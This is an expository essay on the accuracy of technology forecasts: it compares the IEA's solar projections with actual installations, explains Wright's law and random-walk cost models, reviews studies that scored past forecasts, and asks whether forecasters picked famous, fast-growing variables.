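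In its 2010 outlook, the IEA expected the world to add less than 10 GW of solar capacity a year, according to DW's *Is the IEA underestimating renewables?* (2018). At that rate, total capacity would have reached about 85 GW in 2017, but it reached 402 GW. Business Insider describes a later projection of 50 GW a year, with a decline after 2017. pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reported that additions fell to 90 GW a year by 2035 in the main scenario of the 2018 outlook. In the 2023 outlook, they rose to 500 GW in 2030.

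The actual additions below are differences between the yearly totals of IEA PVPS (2026), a solar research programme under the agency.

| Projection | Additions projected | Actual additions |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Under 10 GW a year | 31 GW in 2011, 103 GW in 2017 |
| Early 2016 | 50 GW a year, then a decline | 77 GW in 2016, 146 GW in 2020 |
| 2018 | Down to 90 GW a year by 2035 | 114 GW in 2019, 602 GW in 2024 |
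| 2023 | 500 GW in 2030 | 602 GW in 2024 |

The agency first counted 605 GW for 2025 and later 634 GW. Other counts range from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) figure of 511 GW, reported in pv magazine Australia's *Global solar additions reached record 511 GW in 2025, says IRENA* (2026), to the 664 GW in pv Europe's *Global solar installations hit record 664 GW 2025*. They differ partly because some statisticians measure the output of the panels and others measure the smaller amount of power that can reach the grid. The 2015 outlook had projected only 144 GW a year until 2040 for all renewable sources together, according to RenewEconomy's *IEA talks Energy Transition, but still low-balls future growth* (2015).

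Capacity overstates solar's contribution to the electricity supply, since panels produce nothing at night. Solar capacity overtook nuclear capacity in 2017, but nuclear plants still generated about six times as much electricity that year. By 2025, however, solar supplied more than 8% of the world's electricity, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026), up from less than 0.2% in 2010.

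### How simple extrapolation would have done

Total solar capacity grew from 41 GW in 2010 to 231 GW in 2015, or about 41% a year. A forecaster at the end of 2015 could have extended that rate. A more cautious one could have extended the growth in yearly additions, which had been about 13% a year since 2011. A third option was to hold additions at 50 GW a year, as the IEA roughly did.

| Method | Total in 2020 (GW) | Total in 2024 (GW) |
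|---|---|---|
| Total grows 41% a year | 1,300 | 5,200 |
| Additions grow 13% a year | 610 | 1,130 |
| Additions stay at 50 GW | 480 | 680 |
| Actual | 780 | 2,276 |

After five years, the steepest curve was too high by a factor of 1.7 and the flat line too low by a factor of 1.6, so the two were about equally wrong. After nine years, the flat line was the worst of the three, too low by a factor of 3.3. Refusing to extrapolate amounted to forecasting zero growth in additions, and the agency repeated that error for well over a decade.

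### Wright's law

In 1936 the American aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about a fifth each time the total number built doubled. Engineers have since found similar patterns in many other products. Under Wright's law, the cost of a unit is

c(x) = c₀(x/x₀)^(−b)

where x is the number of units ever made, c₀ is the cost when that number was x₀, and b measures how quickly the cost falls. Every doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), whether it takes one year or ten.

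In 1976 the world had about 0.3 megawatts of solar panels, and a panel, or module, cost about $106 per watt in 2019 dollars. By 2010 capacity had doubled 17 times, to 41 GW, and the price was about $2. Each doubling had therefore multiplied the price by

(2/106)^(1/17) = 0.79

a fall of 21%. By 2019 the total had reached 634 GW, almost four further doublings. Wright's law predicts a price of 2 × 0.79⁴, or about 78 cents per watt. The actual price was about 38 cents. A forecaster who had trusted the trend in 2010 would have been too cautious, though much closer than one who expected panels to stay near $2.

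Manufacturers made panels cheaper by slicing silicon thinner, wasting less of it, getting more electricity from each cell and building larger factories. Land, wiring, labour and other parts of a solar project became cheaper too. The cost of installing large projects fell 88% between 2010 and 2025 (Kizhakedath, 2026, *Solar PV Installation Costs Fall 88% Since 2010*). Capacity doubled almost six times in those years, so the cost of a whole project fell by about 30% per doubling.

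Cheaper solar panels attract more buyers, and the additional production makes panels cheaper again. Other factors also affect how many panels people buy, but a projection that leaves out this feedback will tend to be too low while there are more buyers to attract.

### The agency's reply

The IEA says that its critics misread the outlooks. According to the Q&A published with its *World Energy Outlook 2020* (2020), none of its scenarios is a forecast. The main one, now called the Stated Policies Scenario, is meant to "hold up a mirror to current plans" and trace their consequences. Governments later adopted stronger policies, above all China after 2007, which created demand that the IEA had no reason to include in its earlier outlooks. United Nations demographers defend their population projections with a similar distinction.

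The agency is right that policy matters. Chinese policy helped create the boom and has now interrupted it. In 2025 China began making solar companies sell their power on the open market, at much lower prices than before. Øvrebø (2026) reports in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* that the research firm BloombergNEF expects Chinese installations to drop by 37% in 2026. The IEA expects the world to add 547 GW that year, 14% less than in 2025 and the first decline in more than a decade.

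But additions can keep growing even when policies stay the same. Koomey, in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, examined the 2017 and 2018 outlooks, whose main scenarios kept additions at around 100 GW a year for two decades. If policy had caused the earlier growth, he asked, why would the same policies stop causing growth as soon as the projection began? Wright's law makes flat additions even harder to explain. Adding 100 GW a year for twenty years to the 520 GW of capacity in 2018 would double the total 2.3 times, making panels about 40% cheaper. The scenario thus assumed that buyers would not respond to two decades of falling prices. Koomey suspected that the agency's model contained arbitrary limits on how much solar power a grid could take.

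The agency has also built scenarios that start from a climate target and work backwards to the necessary policies. Pielke, in *Hits and Misses*, draws on a 2025 study of every outlook from 1993 to 2022 and finds that actual solar additions far exceeded those in the target-driven scenarios as well. This suggests that cautious assumptions about policy were not the whole problem. Three researchers from that study's university, LUT in Finland, point out in pv magazine that in the 2022 scenario for net-zero emissions by 2050, additions peak at 657 GW a year in 2040. The world was close to that level in 2025. The agency's scenarios could meet their climate targets with less solar power because they assumed a great deal of nuclear power. Still, if the agency had expected panels to become so cheap, its scenarios would probably have included more of them.

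The reply also does not apply to the agency's market reports, which do contain forecasts. Evans (2021) reported in *‘Exceptional new normal’* that in May 2021 the agency raised its forecast for the growth of wind and solar power by 25%, only six months after its previous forecast.

Some critics suspect political bias. Hans-Josef Fell of the Energy Watch Group told DW that the agency acts for governments that remain committed to fossil fuels. Political bias cannot be the whole explanation, because forecasters with other interests also underestimated solar. Carbon Brief's *Why solar keeps being underestimated* shows that projections by the environmental group Greenpeace were too low. In 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected yearly installations to peak at 120 to 125 GW through 2024, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*. Actual installations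 in 2024 were almost five times as high.

IEA's *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) explains that the agency's revived Current Policies Scenario reflects more than policy. It also assumes obstacles such as weak grids and scarce finance, so it tends to show new technologies spreading more slowly than they recently have. Readers can at least see and dispute that assumption now, whereas in the older outlooks they had to infer it from the projected curves.

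### Forecasting costs from the trend

Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, used Wright's law to make forecasts with a range of error. They also collected projections from the large models that climate researchers use, showing how fast solar costs were expected to fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year, and none exceeded 6%. Costs actually fell by about 15% a year. Over a decade, a decline of 2.6% a year makes solar power 23% cheaper, while a decline of 15% a year makes it 80% cheaper.

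In their own method, the cost changes each year by

change in log cost = −b × (change in log cumulative output) + random shock

They estimated b and the typical size of the shocks from past data. Because shocks accumulate, the range of likely costs widens with every year of the forecast. They tested such methods on the records of more than 50 technologies, then applied them to solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers, which split water to make hydrogen. Each forecast gives the cost of a technology if people build a stated amount of it.

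Way and colleagues then compared three futures: a fast move to clean energy, a slow one and continued reliance on fossil fuels. The fast move was likely to be the cheapest by trillions of dollars, even without counting climate damage. Building clean technologies sooner brings their costs down sooner, whereas the prices of coal, oil and gas have swung widely for more than a century without a lasting decline.

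This conclusion depends on whether production causes the fall in cost. If output grows exponentially, so that x = e^(gt), Wright's law becomes

x^(−b) = e^(−bgt)

and the cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. The same data would appear if costs fell simply because time passed and research continued, and in that case a country could wait for cheap panels without buying expensive ones first. The history of solar power favours at least some causal effect, since many of the savings came from larger factories that nobody would have built without customers.

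Only the first few years of the forecasts can be checked. Solar capacity grew from 1,202 GW at the end of 2022 to roughly 2,900 GW at the end of 2025, about 1.3 doublings. If costs fall 21% per doubling, panels should have become about a quarter cheaper. Chinese panel prices more than halved between late 2022 and late 2024, but manufacturers had built too many factories and were selling at a loss, so production costs fell by less. Battery packs became about 30% cheaper from 2022 to 2025. Companies cancelled many electrolyser projects, and cost estimates for electrolysers outside China rose. Under Wright's law, low production explains why electrolysers did not get much cheaper, but not why they would become more expensive.

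### What a forecaster could have known in 2010

Solar power, unlike most of the trends that failed to continue, had a known mechanism for reducing its cost. Anyone visiting a solar factory could see where the savings came from, whereas G. Harry Stine had no idea what would push spacecraft towards infinite speed.

Manufacturers also now make more than a billion panels a year and can try out an improvement within months. NASA, by contrast, flew the Space Shuttle only a few times a year. Nuclear plants take years to build and often differ from one site to the next, and they did not become as cheap as the Atomic Energy Commission had promised in 1962. In its 2010 outlook, the IEA projected 470 GW of nuclear capacity by 2017, over 110 GW more than the world actually had. A forecaster who favoured small, mass-produced machines over large ones built on site would have adjusted the IEA's solar and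 nuclear projections in the right direction.

The third difference was that solar power supplied only 0.15% of the world's electricity, so its share could double six times and still be less than 10%. Electricity's share of American energy, which Chauncey Starr extrapolated, was already too large to double that many times.

All of this was public knowledge in 2010. Wright's paper was 74 years old, and the price record for panels covered 17 doublings. These facts justified a forecast of much cheaper panels and were a strong argument against projecting a flat line. But a forecaster could not have predicted from them how fast sales would grow, which also depended on subsidies, grids and Chinese industrial policy. The decisive features are also easier to pick out once the winner is known. Electrolysers are made in factories, as solar panels are, and also had a tiny share of their market, hydrogen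 production, but their boom has not happened yet.

Solar power now has less room to grow. It supplies 8% of electricity, so fewer than four doublings would take it to all of today's supply. According to Øvrebø, BloombergNEF sees saturation approaching in several large markets where, on sunny days, grid operators increasingly have to switch solar plants off and the power sells for less.

The IEA expects additions to recover to 632 GW in 2030, almost exactly the 2025 figure. Its forecast for the six years from 2026 totals 3.6 TW, an average of 600 GW a year (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). The projection is flat again, but this time it is an explicit forecast with reasons behind it, and BloombergNEF's figure for 2030 is only slightly higher, at 658 GW. The LUT researchers expected the world to reach 1,000 GW a year by 2030 at the latest. Additions would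 have to grow by about 16% a year from the level the IEA expects for 2026 to reach that figure in 2030.

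## How accurate technology forecasts have been overall

Famous forecasts are a poor guide to how well people usually forecast, because many of them became famous by being spectacularly right or wrong. Several researchers have collected large numbers of forecasts, including forgotten ones, and counted how many came true. The success rates they found range from 10% to 76%, and much of that spread comes from differences in how they counted.

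### Predictions for the twentieth century

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared American predictions from that period with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. General technical expertise improved accuracy a little at best, and expertise in the particular field did not improve it at all. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, as we would expect if proxy errors were common.

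The most closely studied list of technology forecasts dates from 1967, when Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist and co-founder of the Hudson Institute, and his colleague Anthony Wiener named one hundred technical innovations they considered "very likely" by 2000. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) reported that a panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. About 80% of those in computers and communication met that standard, but no other field did better than about 50%.

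According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, the panel of eight experts from industry and universities graded each innovation from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 (an absurd one), with 3 meaning that it had not happened yet. About 45% of the innovations counted as accurate, which required an average grade of 2 or lower. An innovation could pass even if half the panel thought it had not happened, since four grades of 1 and four of 3 average to 2. Business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes did best, while human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst.

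Muehlhauser warned that it is hard to say whether 45% is a good result. Nobody had asked other experts in 1967 how likely they thought the same innovations were, and some entries, such as new techniques for keeping fit, were very vague. Kahn and Wiener also denied that they were trying to predict particular events, but wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser leaned towards reading this as a prediction that at least 90 of the hundred innovations would arrive by 2000, which would make them very overconfident.

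### Getting the date right

Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked dates as well as events. Open Philanthropy commissioned the study and chose the documents, which included reports by NASA, the United Nations and the Club of Rome. Sixteen of them contained 761 forecasts for ten or more years ahead that were specific enough to check, and the researchers could verify 435. A forecast with a single date counted as a success if the event missed that date by no more than 30% of the forecast's length. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003.

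By this standard, 152 forecasts succeeded, or 35%. The main methods compared as follows.

| Method | Forecasts verified | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% |

The apparent advantage of trend extrapolation could reflect differences in quality between the source documents rather than between the methods. All but one of the forecasts based on expert opinion came from a single 1964 RAND study, and all the qualitative trend forecasts came from one NASA report.

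Mullins also concluded that every method beats random guessing, which would succeed 21% of the time. But the statistical test looked only for methods that did significantly worse than guessing, so passing it doesn't show that a method does better. Expert opinion passed even though it scored below 21%, because the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Forecasts for exactly ten years ahead succeeded 34% of the time, and those for more than twenty years ahead 36%. However, longer forecasts could miss by more and still count as successes, from three years either way at ten years to nine at thirty. By the study's calculations, a random guess would succeed 12% of the time for a ten-year forecast and 32% for a thirty-year one. The ten-year forecasts thus did almost three times as well as chance, while the longest ones did only slightly better.

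### Existence and sales

The highest success rate comes from a much more lenient test. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, took 81 statements about the military technology of 2020 from works of the 1990s, including a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists judged the statements in their own fields, mostly scoring them 1 for true or 0 for false. A technology counted if anyone in the world had a fully tested prototype, offered it for sale, or used it, even experimentally.

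The average score was 0.76. The 38 statements about sensing, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, and the 43 about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. Some of the forecasts contradicted each other. In one source, the forecast was that no ground or air platforms would have laser weapons, while in two others it was that aircraft would carry lasers that could destroy other aircraft. Kott and Perconti worked at the Army's research laboratory, which benefits if long-range forecasts look useful for planning research. But they described their criteria in detail and published the full list of statements.

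Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, examined the sales of 40 "breakthrough technologies" that *Technology Review*, a magazine owned by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, named in 2001 and from 2003 to 2005. The magazine had promised that they would soon have a profound effect on the economy. By about 2015, only four had annual sales above $10 billion: data mining, smart power grids, biometrics and distributed storage. Funk also found eight technologies with sales above $10 billion that the magazine had never listed, including smartphones, at $400 billion, and cloud computing.

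| Study | What counted as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wise | Fulfilled or being fulfilled | Under 50% |
| Albright | Judged good and timely | Under 50% |
| Mullins | Happened close to the forecast date | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | Existed anywhere by 2020 | 76% |
| Funk | Sales above $10 billion | 10% |

A military robot that one country has tested would pass Kott and Perconti's test but fail Funk's. Kott and Perconti cite an earlier study in which only 14% of technology forecasts made more than ten years ahead succeeded. That study used the same 30% rule for dates as Mullins, so its low score does not show that its forecasters were worse than the military ones.

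### Kurzweil's 86% and 7%

The same forecaster can receive very different scores. In a widely repeated tally based on Ray Kurzweil's own grading, 115 of 147 predictions were correct and another 12 were essentially correct, meaning a year or two off, for a total of 86%. Dan Luu also graded Kurzweil's predictions and put their accuracy at 7%.

Luu and Kurzweil used different lists of predictions. Luu used the Wikipedia list as it appeared when an article praising Kurzweil's record linked to it. That list drew on several decades of Kurzweil's work, whereas Kurzweil had graded his predictions for 2009.

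They also disagreed about what makes a prediction true. In Mullins's example, a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 came true because someone had built one, but a forecast that they would be commonplace did not. Many of Kurzweil's predictions describe what people will commonly do, such as his prediction that by 2009 they would create most text by dictating to a computer. Dictation software was on sale by then, but most people still typed, so whether the prediction earns partial credit depends on how strict the judge is.

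Finally, Kurzweil was grading his own predictions, and Luu was a critic working alone. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, reported that a panel of volunteers had graded 172 of Kurzweil's statements about 2009 and rated about 42% true or mostly true. A later panel judged more than half of his predictions for 2019 plainly false. These panels are better evidence than Kurzweil's 86% or Luu's 7%, because in each panel several people graded predictions from one book for a single year.

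Some predictions are wrong however they are interpreted. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that within ten years, medical progress would add more than a year to human life expectancy every year. Life expectancy worldwide was rising by about 0.3 years per year, and that rate did not increase.

### Testing formulas on past data

A formula's forecast is a number, so there is less room to argue about its wording. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected 10 to 39 years of data on the cost and production of 62 technologies, from beer to transistors. They then used hindcasting, which meant fitting a formula to the data up to an earlier year and comparing its forecasts with what followed.

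Nagy and colleagues tested six formulas. Wright's law, which links cost to cumulative production, did best. A generalised version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, came close behind. The two gave similar forecasts because production of most of the technologies had grown roughly exponentially, and under exponential growth the formulas are equivalent. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also put Wright's law only slightly ahead. A formula that combined the two laws fitted past data well but made such large and inconsistent forecast errors that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from their final comparison.

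Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to forecast the cost of electricity from home solar systems. They expected 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range from 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they expected 2 cents, with a range from 0.4 to 11. The top of the range was four times the bottom for 2020 and 27 times the bottom for 2030.

### How the error grows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, explain this widening with a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of a technology's cost, then each year

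y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the drift (the average yearly change), and n(t) is a random shock of typical size K. Shocks do not fade in this model. If a shortage of silicon makes solar panels more expensive this year, next year's progress starts from the higher price. By contrast, a forecaster who fits a straight line to the logarithms assumes the price will return to the line.

To forecast, Farmer and Lafond start from the latest cost and extend the average change of the past m years. After τ years, the expected squared error is approximately

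K²(τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from new shocks, which accumulate. The τ²/m term comes from estimating the drift from a limited number of noisy years, since any error in the estimated drift adds up over the whole forecast. The two sources of error are equally large when the forecast reaches as many years ahead as there are years of data, whether that is 33 or five. Beyond that point, the error in the drift matters more.

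Real shocks also tend to come in runs, so one year of fast progress often follows another. Allowing for this roughly doubles the squared error. Farmer and Lafond used 33 years of price changes for solar panels to estimate a drift of −0.10 and a typical shock of 0.15. With those values, their full formula gives the following forecasts for a panel that initially costs $100.

| Years ahead | Median forecast | 95% range |
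|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90 | $67 to $123 |
| 5 | $61 | $24 to $156 |
| 10 | $37 | $9 to $158 |
| 20 | $14 | $1.30 to $136 |

After ten years, the top of the forecast range is 18 times the bottom, and after twenty it is about a hundred times. Even so, Farmer and Lafond gave only a 5% chance that solar panels would cost as much in 2030 as they had in 2013. Their median forecast for 2019 works out at about 49 cents per watt in 2019 money, and the actual price was about 38 cents, well within the range.

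They tested the model on more than 6,000 hindcasts of up to twenty years, and the errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts. Over the longest periods, progress was slightly slower than forecast. Recent forecasts for energy technologies have instead been too pessimistic. Tsai and colleagues describe a 2021 comparison in which costs fell faster than in both expert and formula-based forecasts.

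These tests cover only technologies that left good records. Nagy and colleagues needed at least ten unbroken years of data, which ruled out products that never sold. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies but dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity and crude oil. They chose which to drop using each technology's full record, including data from after the forecast dates. Their results therefore show how steadily costs fell in technologies already known to have become cheaper. To apply those results in 1962, when it promised cheap nuclear plants, the Atomic Energy Commission would have needed to know already whether nuclear costs would fall.

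Forecasts of how widely people will use a technology also have large errors. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) uses S-curves to forecast that solar power will supply about 85 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2050, with a 90% range of 18 to 290 trillion.

### Why computing forecasts scored well

Albright attributes the success of Kahn and Wiener's computing forecasts to trends that were already visible in 1967. Computers were becoming more capable and cheaper, which let more people experiment with them and so kept the trends going.

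Part of the explanation is that the trend was so steep. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of a transistor fell by about 40% a year. Their model's median forecast is that transistors will be about 150 times cheaper after ten years, with a 95% range from 15 to 1,500 times. This forecast is less precise in percentage terms than the one for solar panels, and Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies generally had larger shocks. But even at the pessimistic end of the range, transistors become 15 times cheaper, while solar panels become more expensive at the pessimistic end of theirs. The forecast that businesses would use computers everywhere required only that computers become cheap enough. If they had cost ten times more than expected, this would have happened less than five years later.

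A forecaster in 1967 could not have known from the visible trend that it would last until 2000. American electricity use and the speed record had also grown quickly for decades, yet both trends broke within a few years. Albright knew in hindsight which trends had lasted. Gordon Moore had better evidence than a trend line, because he had checked that much denser chips were physically possible, but he was confident only about the next ten years or so.

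Expert knowledge did not keep computing forecasts accurate once a trend ended. The chip industry's 2001 roadmap, written by engineers who knew the technology as well as anyone, overestimated 2016 clock speeds almost sevenfold. So computing forecasts probably scored high more because the trend lasted so long than because forecasters understood computing especially well. The military forecasts that Kott and Perconti scored are not an independent check, because the same long fall in the cost of chips helped make the information technologies of 2020 possible.

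### Vague, missing and easy forecasts

Anyone who scores old forecasts has to decide what to do with vague ones. Mullins used a dictionary in which "likely" and "probably" meant that an event would happen, and did not count forecasts with "may" or "could". Under this rule, a forecaster who calls ten events 70% likely and sees seven happen scores only 70%, although the probabilities were exactly right, and one who writes only that events "could" happen is never marked wrong. Kott and Perconti removed such qualifications and scored the bare claim, which makes cautious forecasters look bolder than they were.

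Leaving out vague forecasts causes problems too. Funk excluded seven of the magazine's 40 technologies, including "universal translation" and "Bayesian machine learning", because he could find no clear market for them. He placed natural language processing in the group with sales of $1 billion to $5 billion. Software that translates and converses has since become one of the most widely used technologies in the world, so the magazine's choices would look better if he scored them today.

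Missing evidence can affect the measured success rate as much as wording does. Mullins's researchers could not verify about 43% of the forecasts they considered specific enough to check. The overall success rate of 35% would fall to 20% if all of those forecasts had failed and rise to 63% if all had succeeded. The true rate is probably somewhere between, but 35% may be too high, because events with good official statistics are easier to verify and may also be easier to predict.

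The choice of forecasters can determine the result. Luu began with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that all of them had poor records. For comparison, he added people he remembered as having been right. He concluded that accurate forecasters have deep knowledge of their subject, whereas Wise found almost no benefit from expertise. Because Luu chose the second group for their success, his comparison cannot show how many equally knowledgeable people were wrong.

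One of the people he added, the economist Bryan Caplan, scored 100%, mainly by making cautious predictions and betting against other people's bad ones. A high score therefore means little without some measure of how hard the questions were. Kott and Perconti cite a study of mental health care in which the forecasts can be compared with chance. In 1981, forecasters considered 18 possible developments over the next thirty years and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. They were right about 13, compared with the nine or so they would have got right by tossing a coin.

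Most of these studies also start from what forecasters wrote down, so they cannot count the important technologies that nobody mentioned. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation of their own work, and it matters particularly for Charles Stross's argument that the next large change comes from somewhere forecasters are not looking. Funk found eight large markets that were missing from the magazine's lists, twice as many as were on them. But he gathered these examples from the business press to show that the magazine had missed more than it had predicted, and did not try to count every omission.

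## Whether forecasters chose variables because they were salient

Success rates don't show why forecasters chose the quantities they did. Critics such as Charles Stross think forecasters chose quantities that were already famous. If these critics are right, and a quantity is most famous when it is growing fastest, forecasts should cluster around that time and growth should slow soon afterwards.

### When growth peaked

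The table includes one leading forecast for each variable. "Fastest growth" refers to when the growth rate was highest, which can be decades before the quantity stops rising.

| Variable | Forecast | Growth before it | Fastest growth | Growth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World population | 1960 | 1.9% a year in the 1950s | 1968 | 1.8% a year to 2000, about 0.9% now |
| US energy use | 1972 | 4.4% a year in the 1960s | 1960s | 1.1% a year to 2000 |
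| Human speed record | 1961 | About 32% a year from 1952 | 1961 | 4.5% a year to 1969, then zero |
| Transistors per chip | 1965 | Doubling every year | 1959–75 | Doubling every year to 1975, then about every two years |
| Training compute | 2018 | More than tenfold a year | 2012–17 | About threefold a year to 2025 |

The speed figures count the orbital flight that G. Harry Stine expected in 1961 when he drew his curve.

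Energy and speed fit the claim best. The forecast for each came at the end of its fastest growth on record, and the surge ended within a decade. Training compute fits only partly, because its growth slowed just as OpenAI published the trend. It still triples every year, though, which is a surge by any ordinary standard.

Population does not fit the pattern well. Its growth rate was still rising in 1960 and averaged almost the same over the next forty years as in the 1950s. A forecaster who extended growth of 1.9% a year would have predicted about 6.4 billion people in 2000, within 5% of the actual number. Von Foerster and his colleagues went wrong by fitting a hyperbola instead.

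Transistor counts fit worst, since they kept growing exponentially for about sixty years after Gordon Moore's forecast.

The result also depends on which forecast counts as the leading one. Air Force officers extrapolated the speed record in 1953, eight years before its biggest jump. Resources for the Future published its energy forecast in 1963, before most of that decade's rapid growth. If the table used those two forecasts, growth would peak after the forecast in four of five cases.

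Fast growth is also a poor measure of fame. Population was famous in 1960, when *Time* put the population explosion on its cover, and so were speed records. But American energy use became front-page news mainly after the oil embargo of October 1973, when growth in consumption collapsed. The forecasts themselves made transistor counts and training compute famous. Few people outside the chip industry were counting transistors in 1965, and training compute was similarly obscure until OpenAI graphed it.

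### Reasons other than fame

Forecasters may choose a quantity because good figures exist for it, as OpenAI did with compute. But a quantity can have good figures because it was already prominent. The United States created the Energy Information Administration in 1977, after the embargo had made energy a national worry. Forecasting can also improve the figures. Craig and colleagues point out that a detailed energy model exposes gaps in the statistics and encourages officials to fill them.

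Forecasters also chose variables because they had a causal theory about them. Von Foerster and colleagues had a theory of coalitions and used human population as a test case. Moore's analysis of chip-making shaped his forecast more, because it led him to predict in 1975 that the rate would slow, whereas the coalition theory gave no reason for growth to slow unless people deliberately limited births. Stine had no theory, so this explanation doesn't apply to his curve.

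Institutions may also gain from a forecast. The Atomic Energy Commission wanted to sell nuclear plants, and the Air Force officers wanted money for rockets. OpenAI set up a for-profit company in 2019 to raise billions of dollars, largely for computing, and a graph that tied progress in AI to computing helped its case.

An institution's interest can push a forecast down as well as up, even when the variable is salient and surging. American oil imports rose by about 80% between 1970 and 1973, and by that autumn they were probably the most salient number in American energy policy. Yet within a month of the embargo, President Nixon announced a plan to cut them to zero by 1980, with a chart that showed the fall. According to Craig and colleagues, one of whom worked in Washington at the time, the chart had almost no analysis behind it and served to support the policy. Imports were higher in 1980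 than in 1973.

Fame therefore explains the choice of speed better than the alternatives do, although the Air Force's interest helped. A theory could also explain the choice of population, and the Commission's sales campaign could also explain the choice of electricity. Moore's choice can be explained without fame. A proper test would require a list of everything that forecasters of 1960 could have extrapolated, with some measure of how much attention each item was getting.

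### Which forecasts critics remember

The five variables are a biased sample, because a forecast about a famous quantity is easier to remember than one about a telephone company's calls per employee. Even if forecasters in 1960 had picked surging and quiet quantities equally often, critics today would remember mostly the surging ones and conclude that forecasters always chose them.

In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) showed how easily memory distorts a count of this kind. They played people recordings of 39 names. Each list had 19 very famous people of one sex, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous people of the other. Of the 99 people who judged whether a list contained more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Other listeners wrote down the names they could recall, averaging 12.3 of the famous ones and 8.4 of the rest.

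The two psychologists called this the availability heuristic, in which people estimate how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In another experiment, they asked 152 people whether each of five letters, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place. But words that begin with K are easier to think of, and 105 of the 152 people judged the first position more common for most of the letters. The median estimate for each letter was that it came first twice as often as third. People who were paid for accuracy in a version of the experiment did no better.

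A forecaster who asks which changes matter most may make the same mistake and think first of whatever has been in the news. But the experiments tested judgements of frequency, not choices of which quantity to forecast. Tversky and Kahneman also stressed that ease of recall is usually a sensible guide, because common things come to mind more easily. The heuristic applies equally to a critic trying to recall old forecasts.

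People who defend extrapolation remember selectively too. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Futurists have their heads in the clouds* (2021) argues that someone in 1992 could have foreseen much of today's world from trends already under way, such as mobile phones and the internet, and that "it was simply a matter of choosing what to extrapolate." The essay's list leaves out trends that were about to end, such as Japan's economic rise, which many Americans in 1992 expected to continue. Its own forecasts for 2050 include a city on Mars, based on a decade of progress by private space companies.

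### Price's curve for the growth of science

Critics of extrapolation seldom mention one forecast about science itself. Derek de Solla Price, a physicist turned historian at Yale, found that the numbers of scientists and scientific publications had grown exponentially since the seventeenth century. *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science* (Price, 1965) gives a doubling time of 10 to 15 years and total growth of slightly less than a millionfold over nearly three hundred years. In his 1963 book *Little Science, Big Science*, Price called the regularity a "fundamental law", as Pendlebury notes in *Science's Go-Go Growth*.

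He also had a theory to explain the curve. He found that, on average, each published paper receives about one citation a year and a new paper cites about twelve others. Every twelve existing papers therefore support one new paper a year, so the literature grows by a twelfth, or about 8%, annually.

Price chose a surging quantity at a time when governments were spending heavily on research after Sputnik. That choice fits the critics' claim, but his forecast doesn't, because he predicted that the surge would end. He wrote that another hundredfold increase would mean "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Derek J. de Solla Price*). A hundredfold increase takes 6.6 doublings, or 66 to 100 years at his rates, and he put this "scientific doomsday" less than a century away. According to a review of the book in The New York Review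 of Books, trained scientific workers made up about 2% of the labour force. That share could double fewer than six times before every worker was a scientist.

Price believed that growth had already begun to fall behind the old trend in the United States, the Soviet Union and parts of Europe in about 1950. He expected the change from free growth to saturation to take about three doubling times, whatever the height of the ceiling. The logistic curve explains why. If r is the initial growth rate, the time needed to go from a quarter of the ceiling to three-quarters is

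2 ln 3 / r ≈ 2.2/r

while one doubling takes 0.69/r, so the passage lasts 3.2 doublings. Three doublings of 10 to 15 years, counted from 1950, put what Price called "virtual breakdown" between 1980 and 1995.

Later writers disagree about whether Price was right. Goodstein (1994), in *The Big Crunch*, agreed with him. American universities awarded about 10 doctorates in physics a year in 1900, 100 in 1930 and 1,000 in 1970. At that rate of growth, they would have awarded 10,000 a year by the mid-1990s, but the number stopped rising in about 1970 and stayed near 1,000. Goodstein also noted that Price's curve for scientific journals pointed to a million by 2000, while only about 40,000 existed. That comparison is unfair, because Price had plotted all the journals ever founded, and he knew that most soon closed.

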